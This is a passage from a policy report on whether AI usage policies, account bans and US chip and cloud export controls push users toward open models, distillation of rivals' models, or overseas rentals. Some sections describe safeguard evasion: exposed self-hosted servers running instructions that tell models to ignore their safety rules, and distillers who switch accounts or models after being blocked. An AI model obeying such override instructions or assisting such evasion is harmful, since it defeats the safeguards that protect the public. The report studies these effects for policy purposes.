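| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2 |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, at release | 6 |
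| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Open models seem to be further behind closed ones on cyberattacks than on general ability. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model when it was released. Public benchmarks may understate the general gap if developers of open models train on the test questions more than closed developers do. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis, whose data Raschka uses, has rebuilt its main index so that labs can't train on most of the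 test.

### How long a restriction can hold

The gap between closed and open models limits how long an API restriction can keep an ability from a determined user. Suppose a closed model released in January can do something dangerous, and its developer blocks that use from the first day. If open models are four months behind, one of them will be able to do the same thing in May. If the developer notices the problem only in March, the block is effective for only two months. If last year's open models could already do it, the block doesn't keep the ability from anyone willing to switch to one.

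The last case covers a lot of everyday misuse. Writing a convincing phishing email or a sexual story doesn't require the best model of 2026, so an open model is worth nearly as much as a closed one to people who want these things. The quality factor, q, in the leakage formula is therefore high for these uses, but it could be close to zero for an attack on a well-defended network until open models catch up.

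A user who needs to run the model at home has to wait longer, perhaps up to a year. So does anyone who needs an ability that came from a sudden jump. In April 2026, AISI observed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability so far, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it says it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will match this jump as quickly as they matched earlier progress. Barry's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, which would fit a gap that widened after April, but the two institutes use different tests.

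The delay is useful only if defenders use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similarly strong models without safeguards. The delay is short; in 2025 AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

Even a model that is several months behind the leading ones can do damage when defenders are slow. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

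### What usage data show about role-play

If usage policies push people to run models themselves, the effect should be strongest for popular activities that closed providers restrict. Role-play, in which the model acts as a character in a story, game or relationship, is the obvious candidate because it often becomes sexual or violent.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. The researchers work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and at OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. They analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They used category labels from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses, and did not see any of the text themselves. The labels were available from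 May 2025.

Role-play accounted for about 52 percent of the tokens that open models handled, and programming for another 15 to 20 percent. Closed models' share of all role-play traffic on the platform fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late 2025. They kept most of the programming traffic, where a better model saves the user more time. The study suggests that open models attract role-players because they often have weaker content filters, but it did not test this explanation.

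The figures are good evidence that role-players prefer open models, but only weak evidence that they switched from closed ones, because closed models' share can fall without any users leaving. If role-play traffic on OpenRouter grew by two-thirds over the period, closed models handled as much of it at the end as at the beginning, and the whole change in share came from new traffic. The study doesn't follow individual users from one model to another or compare the trend with the dates on which providers changed their rules.

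It also can't separate the content that providers forbid from the rest, because it combines the classifier's category for adult material with role-playing games and other creative dialogue. If open models had gained much more traffic in adult material than in ordinary fantasy games, that would suggest content rules were the cause. Similar gains in both would suggest price or quality.

All of this traffic goes through hosted models. According to the study, a service like the one it covers captures little of the use of small models, which people most often run themselves. The study may therefore miss much of the self-hosting that usage policies cause, and its main finding concerns users who still depend on a model service.

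### What scans of self-hosted servers show

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 such open servers in 130 countries.

That total overstates how many servers were running at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found Ollama on about 21,100 machines in a single day in September 2025, close to the size of that core. But a scan can't find servers that their owners have set up properly, and those are presumably much more numerous.

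At least 201 of the servers, about 0.1 percent of the total, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read the instructions only on servers that revealed them. Some people do run models without safeguards, but this count doesn't show whether they switched from a closed API, and it isn't evidence that most people who self-host do so to escape content rules.

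The open servers found in the scan can make it cheaper to avoid API usage policies. Anyone who finds one can use its model without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. Spammers and fraudsters could use these servers without buying hardware or learning to run a model, though most of the models on them are small.

Some of these servers can be supervised. About a third run in the data centers of the largest cloud companies, which can shut down a customer's machine. Another third are on home and telecom networks, where nobody has similar authority. SentinelLABS could not identify the network type for up to a fifth of the servers.

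### What happens after an account is closed

The most direct evidence of a switch to self-run models would come from people who lost their accounts. SentinelLABS notes that AI developers have reported criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and hacking. These reports suggest that many malicious users still consider a closed model worth the risk of detection. But after a provider closes an account, it cannot see whether the owner opens another account, moves to a different provider, runs an open model or gives up. A security firm that later finds an open model on an attacker's computer has evidence of what the attacker prefers now, but to show a switch it would also need records of the attacker's earlier accounts and when they were closed.

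Locally run image generators pose a similar problem for child-protection bodies. Someone who makes child sexual abuse images on a home computer sends no requests to a provider, so investigators usually find the images only when the person shares them or police seize the computer. Investigators can't tell from the image alone whether its maker first tried a hosted service.

Many of these people may never have tried a hosted service, because they knew that it would refuse or report them. They can still count as displaced if they would have used one that had no such rules. Data on closed accounts would not include them, so even a complete record of what banned users do next would understate the leakage rate.

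### Price, quality and control over data

People have good reasons to use open models even when no policy restricts them. AISI calculated that, at the prices advertised in mid-2026, a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A business with simple, high-volume work could save a lot of money by accepting a slightly weaker model.

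These are prices for hosted models, so a customer who only wants to save money doesn't need to self-host.

The quality of open models probably explains much of the timing of the growth in their use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use rose when developers released strong new open models and stayed high afterwards. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the summer of 2026 as a "breakout period" because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models popular. If usage policies were the main cause, the increases should have followed changes in closed providers' rules.

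Control over data is a stronger reason for self-hosting in particular. PYMNTS describes an Nvidia model that transcribes recorded phone calls on a single chip, so banks can keep the recordings in-house. AISI adds that self-hosted models are dependable because no provider can change or discontinue them. A bank that self-hosts for these reasons also escapes a provider's monitoring, but it didn't move because of a usage policy, so it shouldn't be counted in the leakage rate.

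Role-play is the hardest case to classify because role-players have long conversations and often pay for them themselves, so they care about low prices as well as loose rules. The best test would be a natural experiment. Suppose a closed provider bans sexual role-play, and over the next three months open models' share of sexual role-play rises by 15 percentage points while their share of ordinary fantasy games rises by 5. The 10-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the policy's effect, provided that nothing else changed for sexual role-play alone. OpenRouter has most of the necessary data, but its study did not include this comparison.

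### The open-weight paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to AI can make it less safe. It mainly discusses restrictions on open-weight models, but the reasoning also applies to usage policies. People who lose access to a model still want what it offered, so some will use unapproved tools and others will turn to foreign providers outside Western rules. The activity then becomes harder for regulators to see, as in Paz's account of regulation.

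The paper doesn't claim that this always happens. It acknowledges that access limits can reduce real risks, especially those from models with extreme abilities. It predicts that more users will stay where they can be overseen if offered a supervised alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud. Its preferred solution is to leave models open and build safeguards into the chips.

Its evidence for displacement is weak. It notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, which shows that alternatives exist but doesn't show that restrictions drove anyone to them. It also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This is evidence that people evade bans, but the forbidden tools were public AI services, so those employees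 had moved toward the large providers rather than away from them.

The paper's comparison with encryption is more persuasive. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Model weights are also files that anyone can copy, and a restriction in one country has little effect on weights already available in another.

AISI's findings provide the best reply to the paper, although AISI does not discuss it. Users can move to an uncontrolled model only because somebody has released its weights, which cannot be undone, whereas a closed provider can change its rules as it learns more. While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, a usage policy gives defenders months to prepare, even if some users leave for weaker models. On this view, the risk that users will leave is a reason to be careful about releasing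 the next set of weights rather than to relax the rules on APIs. This argument is much weaker for abilities that open models already have.

Openness can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

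The leakage formula gives the conditions under which a usage policy does more harm than good. Suppose a policy stops 1,000 cases of misuse on an API and 200 of them continue on self-hosted models, a leakage rate of 0.2. If each of those 200 does twice as much harm because nobody interrupts it, the policy keeps 60 percent of its benefit. It would backfire only if each displaced case did more than five times as much harm as before. If open models catch up and the leakage rate rises to 0.6, that threshold falls to about 1.7 times. The paradox is therefore least likely to apply to a new and difficult form of attack, and becomes more plausible as open models become capable of it.

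## Do developers who lack chips or accounts turn to the outputs of rivals' models?

Chinese developers do train their models on the outputs of American ones, and on a very large scale if the American companies' counts are right. It is much less clear that chip controls are the reason, because imitating a strong model saves money even for developers with plenty of chips. The controls probably make rivals' outputs somewhat more valuable, but nobody has measured by how much. Outputs also can't replace the computing power that a large model needs in its first stage of training. Developers who lose their accounts mostly seem to get new ones through resellers, so their activity doesn't move between chips, clouds and models.

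### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. An early example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built in 2023 by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models. Collecting the examples and training the model cost less than $600 in total. Alpaca followed instructions much better than Meta's original model.

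Developers now collect the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers, because a student model learns more from the steps of a solution than from the result alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers who had its model Claude grade answers or invent tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts at tasks.

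Distillation saves a developer the cost of paying experts to write examples, and some of the computing power it would spend finding good solutions by trial and error. The developer still needs a model to train. In pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of words. Post-training then refines how it performs particular tasks, and distillation mostly helps with this second stage. The Stanford team could build Alpaca for $600 because Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

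In February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) by three Chinese developers. Assuming each exchange contains 2,000 tokens of useful text, that makes 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so training a similar model once on the collected text would take roughly 0.2 percent as much computing. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so this would be about 6,000 chip-hours, or three hours on 2,000 chips. Reinforcement learning would take far more computing, since the model being trained has to make its own attempts at each task.

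Distillation can't eliminate the need for advanced computing power or reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. According to Anthropic, the distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so the same capability could do more harm there than in the original.

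### Why chip controls might encourage it

Chip controls leave a developer with less computing power, so anything that saves chip-hours becomes more valuable to it. That includes the outputs of a rival's model, because the rival has already done the computing. The developer then sends more requests to the rival's model API, and the rival's chips do some of the work that the developer can't buy chips for.

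*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, states as fact that China relies on distillation to circumvent the controls. The Reuters story says only that the practice "could undercut" them.

Liu (2026) recounts in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 with relatively little computing power raised doubts about the chip controls. In defense of the controls, Anthropic replies that such advances depend heavily on capabilities distilled from American models, and that distilling them at scale requires advanced chips. The second claim needs qualifying, because the teacher model runs on its provider's chips and collecting its answers takes the distiller almost no computing power. Chips matter for pretraining beforehand and reinforcement learning afterward.

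A chip shortage could lead a developer to collect more outputs from rivals' models or fewer, which complicates the case for displacement. The developer will want more if outputs mainly replace computing. But if outputs mainly make computing more productive, a developer with fewer chips can do less with them and may collect fewer. Both effects are probably real, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

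### Blocked regions and resold access

Restrictions on API access come mostly from the AI companies themselves. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block API traffic from China, which had never been on its list of supported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic excluded companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore was no longer allowed to sign up as a local customer.

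These rules have not kept Chinese users out. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" buy or create accounts in bulk, often with false identities, and pass on requests from customers in China. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, describe this market in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), a joint advisory. It adds that developers also send requests through cloud providers and through aggregators that hide where the requests come from.

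AI developers are only some of the resellers' customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) also lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several users, and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. The regional blocks may therefore have made one kind of distillation easier, since a developer can buy these records without sending any requests to the American company.

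The quality of these records is uncertain. Some resellers charge for a leading model but secretly send the requests to a cheaper one, so a developer may pay for Claude's reasoning and get a weaker model's. This lowers the quality factor, q, in the leakage formula.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what developers do when they lose access. When Anthropic banned a large group of accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Both companies found a substitute within the same layer. A developer could also leave the layer by self-hosting an open-weight teacher model, such as OpenAI's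 GPT-oss-20b, which is on the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled.

### What the American laboratories allege

OpenAI began privately raising the issue of rivals using its models' outputs soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo, it told the House of Representatives' China committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide their origin. According to the memo, as quoted by The News International, the employees also wrote code to automatically collect outputs for distillation.

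Eleven days later Anthropic published numbers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million, through more than 25,000 accounts, between April 22 and June 5. Its September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
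|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two are MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own resale service through a shell company, and SenseTime, which allegedly bought conversations from data vendors.

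The two figures for Alibaba can be compared even though they overlap. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place after May 1, at least 122 million more must have taken place between June 6 and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily volume around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic missed much of the traffic in its first count. If Anthropic did undercount, it would also be hard to read a trend into the rise in DeepSeek's numbers since February.

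The totals also include exchanges used for more than collecting answers to copy. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and DeepSeek did something similar with some users.

A developer short of computing power might forward requests to a rival's model to save the chips its own model would have used. But 30,000 requests a day is very few for a popular chatbot. Anthropic says both companies saved exchanges for training, and they may also have wanted to give their customers better answers.

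### Replies and independent evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. None of the six companies named in the agencies' advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot has told Chinese media that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

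Others have defended distillation itself. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses the technique (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate, but that doesn't answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. The American companies are also open to criticism, because others accuse them of training on data they had no permission to use (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

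Anthropic campaigns for export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so its counts need outside confirmation. The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, and that companies were selling software to automate it. The review supports the claim that the practice is common in China, but it doesn't verify Anthropic's count of exchanges or who controlled the accounts.

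The agencies' advisory gives the accusations official backing, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. Some of its dates also conflict. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August of that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, but only after the period stated.

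The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure covers only V3's chip-hours, at $2 each, and the data was probably a small part of what it omits. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000, less than 4 percent of the published figure. DeepSeek's main saving was the money American companies had already spent developing models that could produce those tokens.

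### How governments have responded

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). It promised to share information with companies, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren found these measures underwhelming. The State Department then told diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

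Stronger measures proved difficult. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models. The government lifted the controls at the end of June. That month the administration also refrained from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

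In July, US officials raised their complaints with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu. The regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, and China told the US to stop politicizing technology and trade (China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026)).

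OpenAI and Anthropic both complained to Congress, OpenAI in a February memo and Anthropic in a June letter, and a House committee took testimony in April. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it.

That leaves most of the work to the companies. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the September advisory urges them to verify customers' identities more strictly and look for accounts that run continuously. It also suggests giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that some suspects will be ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

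### Would these developers have distilled anyway?

Many developers that trained on rivals' outputs would almost certainly have done so even with enough chips. The Stanford researchers who built Alpaca faced no export controls, and American companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests a simpler motive than a lack of chips. MiniMax evidently wanted the best model available to learn from, as would a developer with unlimited chips.

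Alibaba has by far the highest distillation count, despite its large cloud and its rentals abroad. If a shortage of chips were the main cause, the developers with the least computing power should distill the most. Alibaba's lead fits the view that rivals' outputs make a developer's computing more productive, but it could also reflect the company's size, and DeepSeek's daily rate in July was about half of Alibaba's.

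Only the extra distillation that the controls cause counts as displacement:

leakage through distillation = extra outputs collected because of the controls × chip-hours each output saves ÷ chip-hours the controls took away

Suppose the chip controls deprive a Chinese developer of 10 million chip-hours, and it collects 100 million outputs from rivals' models that each save it 0.02 chip-hours. The total saving is 2 million chip-hours, so the leakage rate appears to be 0.2. If the developer would have collected 80 million of those outputs anyway, the controls caused it to collect only the other 20 million, which save 0.4 million chip-hours, and the true rate is 0.04. The 80 million outputs still help China catch up, but lifting the controls wouldn't stop the developer from collecting them.

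The American companies could use their own records to estimate how many more outputs are taken for distillation because chips are scarce. If scarcity drives distillation, attempts from China should have risen relative to attempts from countries that could buy any chip while the United States was restricting the H20, from April to July 2025, and fallen afterwards. The effect might be small because the H20 is mainly an inference chip, and the companies would have to account for improvements in their detection. None of their published counts is detailed enough for this comparison.

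Recent delays give some idea of how well rivals' outputs replace chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected release in November 2026, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to new limits on overseas computing and American companies' tighter defenses against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation slows the post-training behind intermediate releases, while losing remote computing power hurts the pretraining of flagship models.

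Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may also be losing access to American models. But Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting 23 million exchanges in three months, and the company still expects to slow down without its rented overseas computing, which suggests that rivals' outputs are not a good substitute for chips.

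## What have US rules covering both chips and clouds closed, and what have they left open?

US rules now require a licence for the kind of large overseas rental that let Chinese companies train AI models on chips they could not buy. Those companies can still rent chips inside the United States or in small amounts abroad, and they can use chips that US law doesn't effectively reach. The rule took effect only on November 19, 2026, and existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence. Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a quite different approach and would have limited how many chips most countries could import, but BIS never enforced it.

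### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), five days before it left office. Suppliers would have needed a licence to ship advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions and limits that depended on the country:

- Companies from 18 close allies, including Japan, the UK and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a numerical limit.
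- Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, had a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- D:5 countries and Macau stayed under the existing ban.

Small orders needed no licence and didn't count toward the quota, so a university in Malaysia could still have bought a few servers. National Law Review gives the limit for small orders as 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

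Large cloud companies could avoid the quotas if BIS authorized them as data-center operators. An authorized company from the United States or an allied country had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in those countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100e could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Companies from quota countries could apply for a separate authorization that allowed each one about 320,000 H100s in a given country by the end of 2027.

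The quotas would have limited both renting and smuggling, since fewer chips in Malaysia would have left fewer to rent or divert. But they would have affected the known rentals unevenly. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwells come to about 83 million TPP, three times the small-order limit, so its Jakarta provider would have needed a licence. The chips would also have used about a tenth of Indonesia's quota. Tencent's contract was more than six times as large, but its provider is Japanese, and no quota would have applied if the chips were in Japan or another allied country. The rule could easily have moved Chinese customers from Southeast Asia to Japan or Europe, which is relocation within the cloud layer.

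The rule would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, including one trained abroad on US chips. This was aimed partly at theft and partly at renting, because a Chinese developer could have rented the chips but could not lawfully have received the finished weights without a licence.

This part of the rule had two large gaps. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only a few times 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. The control also excluded published weights, and many Chinese developers publish theirs.

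### Eighteen months without a replacement

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and several US allies had protested the rule.

BIS published three pieces of guidance instead. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law even outside the United States, because BIS believed Huawei had probably relied on US technology without a licence. Another covered chips that a foreign cloud provider would use to train models for Chinese companies. A supplier of those chips might need a licence if it knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but this condition didn't cover ordinary chatbots.

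The third piece of guidance listed warning signs of smuggling. It drew exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A 10-megawatt data center could power about 7,000 H100 chips, assuming each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling.

Dropping the rule also left companies unsure whether a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad still needed a licence to buy advanced chips, as BIS had required since November 2023. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement remained in force wherever the subsidiary was. For another six months, it was unclear whether the same subsidiary could rent the chips.

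### How the new control works

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 15, 2026. BIS's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that people within the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, controls the renting of computing power by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. As in the older controls, a company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS will decide applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue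 with its approval, though nobody knows yet how many.

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the data center's direct customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation, which covers a customer from outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. A Singapore company that rents 400 B200s to train a model for a Chinese bank would be covered. Read literally, the wording would also cover a Singapore company that uses the same chips to run its own chatbot for Chinese businesses, so a rule about supplying chips would restrict a model service.

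The control also still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Thai data center buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba a year later. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Thailand, so the operator needs a licence even if another company imported them. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn their buyers about this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

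Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the control. US export law normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of US content. Holland & Knight points out that companies can't use this exemption for servers with advanced chips if they have reason to know of a restricted use.

### How low the threshold is

BIS did not say how many chips make up 12 million TPP, but National Law Review has worked it out. The threshold is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit, and a single medium-sized server room can exceed it:

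| Rental | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12.0 million | 1 |
| 334 B200s | 12.0 million | 1 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 82.8 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ChinaTalk's central estimate of all Chinese rentals abroad | 16.2 billion | About 1,350 |

Five racks of 72 B200s each are enough to exceed the licensing threshold. Both contracts with known numbers would now need a licence, even INF Tech's smaller one.

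A customer just below the threshold can fine-tune a large model or train one like DeepSeek's V3, but probably can't train one that competes with the leading models of 2026. It can rent 757 H100s, which provide about 18,000 chip-hours a day. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so this customer could train a similar model in about five months. A model that needs 10^26 operations would take more than ten years if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

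The threshold measures how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long it uses them. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 7,570 for a month is at about ten times the threshold, even though it uses less computing in total. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have measured total computing instead. BIS's measure is easier for a supplier to check before a sale, but it is a poorer guide to what the customer can train.

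The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centers to stop customers from splitting a large rental into small ones. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and the links can be digital or physical. Tencent would need at least 46 separate sites to keep its 15,000 B200s below the threshold at each one, and those sites would probably count as one if it connected them for a single training run.

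Splitting is more practical for serving users. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated providers in different countries and spread its chatbot's traffic among them. The company's software might mean the sites are legally linked, but each provider would see only one rental below the limit and have no obvious way to discover the other nine.

### Checking the customer's customers

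A supplier breaks section 744.24 only if it knows of the restricted use, though under the EAR knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. An ordinary knowledge test gives suppliers some reason not to ask. To remove that incentive, BIS now requires them to get information about how a data center checks its customers, including whether owners from China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly control any of them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

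The checks therefore cover two layers of contracts, between the supplier and the data center and between the data center and its customers. They cover a third layer when a customer trains models for someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information these checks require. The rule moves what *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* calls the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a company can't see, further out.

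Alibaba reportedly used a shell company to deal with Megaspeed. A check of the direct customer would have found only a Singaporean company. An ownership check should find Alibaba if the shell company answers truthfully or the operator can get its records. But complete, false papers would not trigger the presumption, because the supplier would have no missing information. The new checks are therefore weakest against deliberate fraud.

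BIS asks about ownership and control partly because a Chinese company might otherwise avoid the restrictions by spinning off a foreign affiliate. Holland & Knight thinks the wording expands the older test, which was based on the ultimate parent. It is unclear how the wording applies to a start-up with Chinese founders that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has investors from several countries. If only the headquarters counted, the start-up might no longer be considered Chinese, but a cautious supplier could still refuse to serve it.

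### Existing rentals and the older 50 percent test

Data centers that already provide significant computing power to D:5 companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and kept the same customers may have made no new transfer for BIS to license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

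The threat of losing access to new chips could still deter cloud companies, even without a clear prohibition. A Malaysian cloud company that can't get Nvidia's next generation of chips will struggle to keep its other customers, but an operator that plans to run its current chips until they wear out has much less to lose.

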